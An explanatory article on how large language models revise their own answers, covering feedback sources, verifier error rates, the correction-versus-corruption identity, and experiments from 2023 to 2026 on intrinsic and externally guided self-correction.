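# Feedback sources for LLM self-correction and how reliably they reveal errors

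## How a revision loop works and how a feedback source is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers, computer code and other documents. In self-correction, the model revises an answer while in use, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Some researchers use the term only when the model relies solely on its own judgement. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses a broader definition that also covers revision with the help of tools or outside knowledge. Under this definition, the narrower case is called intrinsic self-correction, and information about an answer that comes from outside the model that wrote it is called external feedback.

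The simplest methods ask a model to criticise its own answer and write a better one, on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Some early methods improved answers, but in 2023 experiments, models replaced some right answers with wrong ones. The results seem to depend largely on where the feedback comes from, and researchers disagree about which sources are reliable.

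### Answer, feedback, revision, stop

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's first program sorts the list and returns the middle element. The programmer has a test suite, a file of inputs and their correct outputs. One test runs the program on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, for which the correct output is 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. The program returns 3. The model receives the original request, its program, and the failed test, and writes a second version that averages the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. The second version passes every test, so the loop stops.

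The four steps of a revision loop are an answer, feedback on it, a revision, and a rule for stopping. Some methods skip the feedback and just ask for an improved answer, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. Coding agents, systems in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps, routinely go through the loop. Anthropic's guide *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) describes its coding agent's cycle as gathering context, acting, verifying the work and repeating. In OpenAI's guide *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026), an agent reviews outdated documentation, repairs a copy, validates it, and uses any failures as input to the next repair. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives an example of a stopping rule, in which an agent works until a web page's performance score reaches 90 or it has tried five times.

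Feedback can help with detection (showing that something is wrong), location (showing where the error is) and repair (supplying a fix). The failed median test provided only detection, and a bare "wrong" does the same. A compiler's error message usually also points to a line, and a colleague's comment may contain the fix.

Models can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, but did better on all five reasoning tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions,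 but corrected only 45 when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and equally dated Anthropic model, recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions, but corrected 43. Evidently a model can correct an answer by working the problem again, even if it never recognised the answer as wrong.

Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The 137 detections could therefore reflect an ability to recognize errors or just a tendency to call solutions wrong. Li also tested hints about the error's location that the models had generated themselves. With these hints, corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku, but rose from 5 to 8 for DeepSeek-Chat, out of only 30 errors. These hints could be wrong, unlike the locations that Tyen and colleagues supplied.

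### Six sources and four properties

Feedback comes from six kinds of source. One is running code, as in the median example. Rule checks test output against a fixed written rule, such as that a file must contain certain fields or that each step of a formal proof must follow from the last. Search engines and other tools, such as databases, supply facts. People comment on answers or approve them. A second model can review the first model's work, or the first model can judge its own. Many loops combine several sources. The documentation loop in OpenAI's guide first executes the repaired document, then has a model judge it on points such as whether a reader could run it from scratch without hidden steps.

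The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the answer, such as a program, a person or a model. In experiments, researchers sometimes use the known correct answer, called an oracle label, as the verifier to decide whether the model should revise. This label is not available in real use, and anyone who had it would not need the revision loop.

Four properties of a source determine how much it can contribute.

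**False acceptances** are wrong answers that the verifier passes; many papers call them false positives. If the programmer had tested only lists of odd length, the first median program would have passed. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls it the blind-spot rate and points out that a loop removes the errors its verifier can detect and keeps the others. The remaining errors are therefore the ones this verifier is worst at finding, and running it again will not help much.

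**False alarms** are correct answers that the verifier rejects. For example, a test might expect the median of 5, 1, 3 to be 1 because its writer forgot to sort the numbers. A correct program returns 3 and fails. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that when models wrote tests for their own programs, the tests rejected correct programs more often than wrong ones on two standard sets of short programming problems. A false alarm does harm if the model rewrites its program to satisfy the test, but not if it leaves the program alone.

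**Coverage** is the share of the user's requirements that a check tests. The programmer may also want the function to be fast on a million numbers, to give a clear error message for an empty list, and to be readable. Four tests on short lists check none of these. Low coverage leads to false acceptances, but it should be treated separately because fixing it requires new tests, and making the existing four more accurate would not help.

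The last property is **independence from the cause of the error**. Suppose the model confuses the median with the mean, writes a program that computes the mean, and then writes its own tests. For the list 1, 2, 9, the test expects 4 and the program returns 4, so the test passes, although the median is 2. Tests written by the human programmer would have exposed the mistake. Because independence depends on what caused the error, a verifier outside the model is not always independent. If the model got a false statement from a widely copied web page, a search may return the same page, and a second model may have trained on it.

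### Correction and corruption

Revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right answer wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) tracks both effects by scoring every answer to a set of problems before and after revision, using the same rule. The baseline accuracy p₀ is the share of answers that are right before revision, and p₁ is the share that are right afterwards. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The corruption rate γ is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

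Of the share p₀ that was right, p₀(1 − γ) survives. Of the share 1 − p₀ that was wrong, (1 − p₀)c becomes right. Adding the two gives p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c, and subtracting p₀ from both sides leaves

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is a matter of counting and holds for any revision step on the problems where someone has measured it. Revision raises accuracy only if the first term exceeds the second, which rearranges to the break-even condition

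c > γp₀/(1 − p₀)

The fraction p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for every wrong one, and it grows quickly as a model improves. At a baseline accuracy of 95%, 1,000 answers include 950 right ones and 50 wrong ones. A corruption rate of 2% makes 19 of the right answers wrong, so revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more than 19 of the 50 wrong ones, a correction rate above 38%.

| Baseline accuracy | Right answers per wrong answer | Correction rate that offsets 2% corruption |
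|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 99% | 99 | none (it would have to be 198%) |

At 95%, a corruption rate above one in 19, or about 5.3%, means a loss even if revision mends every single error.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same identity and reports two cases that show the effect of baseline accuracy. Two of Meta's Llama models revised their own answers without outside feedback, and each corrected 35.0% of its wrong ones. The smaller model corrupted 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K, while the larger one corrupted only 5.4% on yes-or-no reading questions. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger one's fell by 1.1. The smaller model had started at 17.4%, so it had few right answers to corrupt, while the larger one had started at about 89%.

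Reitich's main example uses two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and 500 program-generated arithmetic problems with up to five levels of nested operations. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again with the other model's worked solution in view. It was not asked to criticise or check that solution.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
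|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.838 | 0.346 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Accuracy after | 0.674 | 0.852 |

For Llama 3.2, the identity gives 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 = 0.064 − 0.228, which matches the observed fall of 0.164. The model corrected nearly 40% of the wrong answers, but even correcting all 81 would not have made up for the 114 right answers it lost. With the roles reversed, the identity gives 0.654 × 0.804 − 0.346 × 0.058, a gain of 0.506.

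That gain looks less impressive given that the pair got 426 answers right and Llama 3.2 alone got 419. A user could have had most of Mistral's gain by asking Llama 3.2, the stronger model, directly. So when feedback comes from a stronger model, comparing the loop with the reviser's own baseline can overstate the loop's benefit.

Both rates can vary for the same model. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when a helper text from Mistral was added to the same request. The rates also depend on the mix of problems. For Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions, rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a fresh sample of the same mix with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points. The average error rose to 7 points when every problem came from one difficulty level.

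Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate how often revision corrects wrong answers and how often it corrupts right ones. In one of the 2023 experiments on intrinsic self-correction, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Revision therefore corrupted eight more answers than it corrected, but it could have corrected anywhere from 0 to 9 and corrupted anywhere from 8 to 17.

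### From verdicts to accuracy

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) relates a verifier's false acceptance and false alarm rates to how often answers are corrected or corrupted, for loops in which the model revises only what the verifier has flagged. A wrong answer becomes right if the verifier catches it and the model then fixes it, so the correction rate is the catch rate (one minus the false acceptance rate) times the fix rate. A right answer becomes wrong if the verifier raises a false alarm and the model then breaks the answer, so the corruption rate is the false alarm rate times the breakage rate.

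If a verifier catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of right answers, and the model fixes half the flagged errors and breaks half the flagged right answers, the correction rate is 40% and the corruption rate is 2%. With a baseline accuracy of 95%, this fairly good verifier raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

Better detection alone may not change that figure much. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates the net gain in right answers from flagged answers only. If a detector flags N answers and a share π of them are wrong, the net gain is N(πR − (1 − π)D), where R is the fix rate and D the breakage rate. With 540 retries, doubling the measured fix rate to 24.5% would bring an estimated gain of 66 answers, and a fix rate of 50% would bring 187. The estimate assumes that the errors a detector flags are no harder to fix than the rest.

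Repeating the loop does not remove the break-even condition. If c and γ stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel, at (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives c/(c + γ), which does not depend on the starting accuracy. With a correction rate of 40% and a corruption rate of 2%, accuracy moves towards 95.2%, whether the model starts at 60% or 99%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result, building on the distinction in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Its predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of revision across eight models and eight sets of problems. All of those runs were intrinsic self-correction. It is less clear that the rates would stay constant in a loop with external feedback, where the easy errors are corrected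 first.

A loop that cannot stop keeps revising correct answers and may break them. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes a code-repair experiment in which the model had to revise in every round. With detailed, up-to-date feedback from running the code, 82.0% of runs had a correct program after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By then, 16.0% of runs had found a correct program and lost it. With only a pass-or-fail signal, the figures were 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%. Stopping at the first correct program would have avoided those losses, but it requires a verifier that can recognise a correct program.

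### Verifier gain

In some loops, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and after a rejection the model writes a new answer from scratch instead of revising the old one. The relevant measure is then how often accepted answers are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them.

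Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the false acceptance rate. Right answers that pass make up p₀t of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p₀)f. Hence

verifier gain = p₀t / (p₀t + (1 − p₀)f) − p₀

If a model's baseline accuracy is 0.6, 60 of 100 answers are right, and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers passes 54 of them. With a false acceptance rate of 0.3, the verifier also passes 12 of the 40 wrong answers, so 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. That is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the baseline. With a false acceptance rate of 0.8, it passes 32 wrong answers, so only 54 of the 86 accepted answers are right, or 63%. The gain falls to 3 points, even though the verifier still accepts 90% of right answers.

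The gain from verification depends on the ratio of t, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, to f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Before verification, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 3 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. If t and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and there is no gain, however strict or lenient the verifier is.

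The pass rate is a poor substitute for this figure. In the example, it rises from 66% to 86% as the verifier gets worse, while the answers stay the same. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) similarly warns that in loops that do revise, true quality can peak and then decline over the rounds, and that a system that tracks only its pass rate will overestimate what the repairs achieve.

Verifier gain can also overstate how much a loop improves accuracy, because the formula pools easy and hard problems. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, then with t at 0.9 and f at 0.3, the formula gives 75% accuracy among accepted answers. But a loop that retries until an answer is accepted will eventually accept a wrong answer to every hard problem, so its accuracy stays at 50%. To reach 75%, it would have to give up on a problem after a rejection, leaving some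 problems unanswered.

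## The view that a model needs a signal from outside itself

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 led many researchers to conclude that a model cannot reliably correct its own reasoning, and that revision helps only when external feedback shows what is wrong. These researchers were reacting to a run of papers from early 2023 that were optimistic about self-correction. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they cannot settle what current models can do. But they show how easily a revision loop can seem to work when the useful signal comes from something other than the model's own review of its answer.

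### Where the early gains came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to making code faster. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a note about what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, and gave it those notes for the next attempt. The model completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game and solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which GPT-4 alone had reached 80%. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), which asks a model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on all eight reasoning benchmarks tested,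 for example from 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K.

RCI's reasoning results depended on oracle labels. The loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the known correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reported this, and added that without the label the model sometimes found fault with correct answers. Accuracy then matched that of the unrevised answers on half of the benchmarks and fell below it on the rest. Reflexion also used the label in its tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the known one and gave the model the result. Reflexion's game and programming results are sounder because their feedback came from the game's responses and from running code, which a real user could also have.

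Self-Refine's main experiments used no labels, and on GSM8K self-refinement raised three OpenAI models' scores by only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the models' failure to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an oracle label identified the wrong answers to revise, the gains rose to 4.8, 1.4 and 0.7 points.

Self-Refine's large gains came on open-ended tasks, and some of those gains reflected weak first prompts. One task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the task with GPT-3.5. With the original first prompt, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a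 first prompt that asked for all the concepts, the first answers covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found other weak first prompts in Self-Refine, including some whose worked examples had the wrong labels.

### Revision with and without labels

Huang and colleagues then ran the same kind of loop with and without the oracle label. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for at most two rounds. The loop stopped at the first right answer when the label was available, while the model had to decide whether to keep its answer when it wasn't. The questions came from GSM8K, HotpotQA, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and GPT-4 answered samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA).

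| Accuracy (%) | First answer | One round, no label | Two rounds, no label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

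All the scores rose, but only with the label. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If a program used the label to detect wrong answers and guessed at random among the untried options, it would correct half of the wrong first answers within two tries, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so its reviews may have contributed very little.

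Accuracy collapsed to 38.1% without the label because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are usually related to the question, and an instruction to find problems with an answer pushes the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore tried other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one that told the model to assume its answer could be either correct or incorrect. Accuracy still fell with every wording, but much further for Llama 2. On GSM8K, two rounds of revision took Llama 2 from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, and GPT-4-Turbo from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%. In a sample of 200, GPT-4-Turbo's fall to 91.0% is a difference of one question, so its results are evidence that revision did not help, rather than that it did damage.

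GPT-4's losses on GSM8K look more serious. In the run with labels, it never revised a right answer, so its rise from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 must have come from exactly four corrections, as Reitich points out. In the first round without labels, GPT-4 changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' diagnosis that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was right.

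"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested debate, in which several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.2% on GSM8K after one round of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used six responses. Self-consistency, which samples a model several times and takes the most common answer, reached 85.3% with the same number. With nine responses each, self-consistency scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%. In these tests, reading each other's answers therefore gave the copies no advantage over a simple vote.

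### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues examined whether the obstacle to self-correction was finding errors or fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order. For four of the five kinds, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in only 52.9% of solutions.

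Models that checked more thoroughly, by reasoning about each step and judging it separately, were much more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none. Tyen and colleagues attribute this to the number of checks, since each one is another chance for a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake without having to find it, researchers gave the model the mistake's location. The model kept the earlier steps, replaced the wrong one with a different step, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Because redoing part of the work would correct some answers by chance, the researchers also repeated the procedure from a random step, which corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location therefore helped, though most wrong answers stayed wrong.

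The procedure also corrupted some right answers that PaLM 2 had reached despite a faulty step. In puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, the procedure corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and corrupted 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that at these rates a baseline accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but a baseline of 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% is a rough figure because it represents three answers out of 45.

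The problem persisted in later models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first error in a student's maths solution, and found that they struggled even when given a correct reference solution. This result is awkward for the sceptical view as well as for the optimists, because the models had the kind of outside information that is supposed to make the difference and still could not reliably use it to locate a mistake.

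### Self-critique against a sound verifier

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the clearest comparison between a model's own verdict and an external one. It uses problems that have many possible answers, so that a model cannot succeed by eliminating options, and whose answers a short program can check. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

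GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In one version of the loop, GPT-4 also judged and criticised its own attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In another, the judge was a sound verifier, a program that never accepts an answer that breaks the rules of the problem. The verifiers in this experiment also accepted every right answer. A real user could run such a verifier because it checks answers against the problem itself and, unlike an oracle label, doesn't require the solution in advance.

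| Problems solved (%) | Single attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Verifier gives pass or fail | Verifier names first error | Verifier, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

False alarms caused most of the harm in graph colouring. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that did not exist, and the loop then replaced them with worse ones. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. It judged plans better in Blocksworld, where it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones. Self-critique raised the Blocksworld score from 40% to 55%, which is an exception to the claim that models cannot improve their own work, although every version with the sound verifier scored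 higher still.

A moderately accurate judge may not be enough when right answers are rare. In Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10% of bad expressions and rejected 21% of good ones. At those rates, if 5 of 100 first attempts were right, it would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

In the last column of the table, GPT-4 received no feedback. It got the same prompt up to 15 times, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one. This kept most of the gains and sometimes exceeded them. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the benefit came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism mattered little. Their Blocksworld figures don't quite fit that conclusion, because naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while fresh attempts reached only 68%. For at least one kind of problem, then, the model made good use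 of an explanation.

### Conditions for success and for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field up to May 2024 and reached a more qualified version of the sceptical view. They found no major study in which a model improved its answers in general tasks, under fair conditions, by being prompted to give feedback on them. Self-correction did work when models had reliable external feedback, for example from running code, and when developers had trained them on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. The reviewers concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, since studies widely agreed that models could revise well once they had reliable feedback.

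Kamoi and colleagues also identified two kinds of task in which a model's own feedback can be enough. In the first, the answer can be split into parts that are easier to check. A model asked to name politicians born in New York might include someone born elsewhere, yet give the correct birthplace when asked about that person alone. In the second, checking is trivial, such as confirming that a sentence contains five required words. They put Game of 24 in this group because anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. But GPT-4's score on the game fell from 5% to 3% when it judged its own answers, so the check was not yet easy for that model.

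Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They accepted that a model may judge the style or offensiveness of its responses well enough to improve them, which would explain why Self-Refine did better on dialogue than on maths.

Much of the early disagreement arose because researchers were testing different claims. One claim is that a model can improve its best first answer alone, another that it can do so with outside help, and a third that the final result beats other ways of spending the same computation. Kamoi and colleagues' rules for a fair test follow from these distinctions:

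- The experiment should not use oracle labels, whichever claim it tests.
- To show that revision improves a model's best answer, the first prompt should state the task as fully as the feedback prompt does.
- The first attempt should also have access to the same tools where possible. If a model searches the web only while revising, the gain may come from the search and not from the revision. Running code is different, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.
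- A claim to beat other methods needs a comparison at similar cost with strong alternatives, such as self-consistency or choosing the best of several answers.

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also say that researchers who report a negative result should use a strong feedback prompt and state if the model lacked tools that a real user would have. Most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including Huang and colleagues', had used simple feedback prompts, which Kamoi and colleagues thought could be improved. The failures of 2023 are therefore good evidence about simple requests to review an answer, but weaker evidence about the best those models could have done.

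### The argument from lack of new information

The experiments have a natural explanation, which would apply to any model:

1. A model that reviews its own answer has the same weights and training data as the model that wrote it.
2. It also works from the same context, to which the answer adds only what the model itself produced.
3. The review therefore contains no information about the world that the model lacked when it answered.
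4. Telling whether the answer is right takes information that the model lacked, because otherwise it would have answered correctly at once.

The model therefore cannot reliably find its own errors. Huang and colleagues make the fourth point by asking why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer at the first attempt. They argue that the first answer to a well-designed prompt should already be the best the model can give. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the question and may lead it away from a good answer.

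The first three steps are hard to dispute. Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A self-review is produced from the weights, the context and some random sampling, so it cannot contain more information about the world than the weights and the context already did.

The argument holds when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If its training data gave the wrong year for a minor treaty, the model will rely on the same wrong year when it reviews its answer. A review also cannot reveal a change made to a software library last week or a preference the user never mentioned. The model may notice that it is unsure and decline to answer, which is useful, but it cannot supply the missing fact.

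More rounds of review may entrench an error. Liangming Pan, a researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, and colleagues tested six models on translation, text generation and maths. All six favoured their own output, and the bias grew over successive rounds. The revisions often improved the wording but not the substance.

The fourth step fails for slips, meaning errors that a model makes although it has everything it needs to avoid them. Suppose a model is asked to write 8051 as a product of two primes and answers 83 × 93. Multiplying gives 7719, which exposes the error, and multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the correct answer. Neither multiplication uses facts about the world beyond those in the problem. Checking an answer also takes much less computation than finding one. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to reach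 83, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication (and, if necessary, a test that both factors are prime). The data-processing inequality does not rule out this correction, because the question already determines the answer and the model lacked only computation.

The sceptics' own experiments show that a model can improve its answers without external feedback. Self-consistency, which samples several answers from the same model and takes a vote, raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2% with nine samples. Voting helps because a slip often occurs in some samples and not in others, so the right answer wins unless wrong answers dominate. In Stechly and colleagues' four kinds of problem, a vote among 15 answers changed the score by at most two points.

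Stechly and colleagues reply that the claim about checking being easier than solving comes from the theory of computation and applies to systems that carry out the check step by step. If a language model mostly retrieves text resembling what it has seen, they argue, the difficulty of the computation should hardly matter, and checking need not be easier for it than solving. The graph-colouring results support their argument, because the check only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection, and GPT-4 still rejected nearly every correct answer.

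This reply, though, concerns how well a particular model calculates, not what information it has. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 only expressions that do equal 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but declared only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes rejected an answer after calculating it correctly, even though it had all the information it needed. Better training could fix this kind of failure, but no amount of training in how to check answers would give a model information about a change made to a software library last week.

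## The view that a model can learn to check its own work

The models that failed to correct themselves in 2023 had little or no training in doing so. Supporters of self-evaluation argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and that training can teach a model to take advantage of this. They say models often fail to use what they already know, and that better training can fix this even if a review adds no facts about the world.

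An early defence of this view attributed failures of self-correction to the prompts. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, pointed out that asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that the answer is wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, and set it to pick the most probable next word each time, which removes most of the randomness. On CommonSenseQA, the instruction to find problems had roughly halved accuracy, while the neutral request raised it from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%. Neutral wording prevented the damage but added at most 0.6 percentage points, and larger gains came from training.

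### The generation-verification gap

Sudoku, like factoring, is easier to check than to solve. Checking a finished grid only means confirming that it keeps the given digits and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Naming the winner of a minor election in 1950 is different, because confirming the name seems to take the same knowledge as supplying it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a measurement. A model writes many answers to each problem, scores them, and discards those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. If J is average accuracy, f the model that writes the answers, and f_g the same model after a verifier g has filtered its answers, then

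gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

This is almost the same as verifier gain, but it filters answers within each problem and then averages over problems. A problem the model never solves therefore adds nothing to the gap, however good the verifier is. When f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model can improve its results by choosing among its own answers. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room for improvement. If 60% of a model's answers to a problem are right, and 82% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 22 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 55%.

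The researchers measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The smallest models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had a gap of zero or below with nearly every scoring method, although they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing before giving a score. Some medium-sized models gained nothing when they only labelled answers as correct or incorrect. With the better scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

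Most models gained nothing on information retrieval, or on reasoning tasks that exceeded their ability to reason and plan. An easy check therefore helps only a model that can carry it out. Checking a Sudoku grid is simple, for example, but that does not help a model that loses track of which digits it has seen in a row.

Later results on facts are more complicated. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so for a while a model could confirm a cure that it could not name. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers going back to 2002. They could both recall and recognise the best-known facts,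 could do neither for the most obscure, and could recognise but not recall some of those in between.

This weakens the argument that a model with enough information to catch its error would have answered correctly the first time. A model's weights can contain enough information to recognise a fact but not enough to recall it. But Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether models could judge answers supplied by someone else. A model may be worse at rejecting its own wrong answers, because it produces answers that it already rates as plausible. That would explain why Song and colleagues found so little benefit when models filtered their own answers to factual questions.

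A self-check can also pass an outdated answer. Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but they often confirmed both the new answer and the old one. The new training sentences never said that the old fact was false, and real news articles rarely do so either.

### Training a model to revise

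Teaching self-correction the obvious way, by training a model to imitate collected wrong answers and their corrections, makes the model learn from errors that differ from its own. It may also learn to write the best answer it can and repeat it when asked to revise.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which has the model learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. SCoRe works as follows:

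1. The model answers a problem, receives a standard request to look for errors, and answers again. It gets no information about whether the first answer was right.
2. In the first stage of training, the model earns a reward if its second answer matches the known solution. A penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training, so it can increase its reward only by revising better.
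3. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards. The model also earns a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and pays an equal penalty for the reverse. Repeating a good first answer no longer earns as much as a real correction.

On MATH, the trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, which added 5.8 points, and lost 1.4 points by changing right answers to wrong ones. Before training, it had corrected 9.5% of its wrong answers but lost 15.8 points. Most of the improvement in self-correction therefore came from learning to change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

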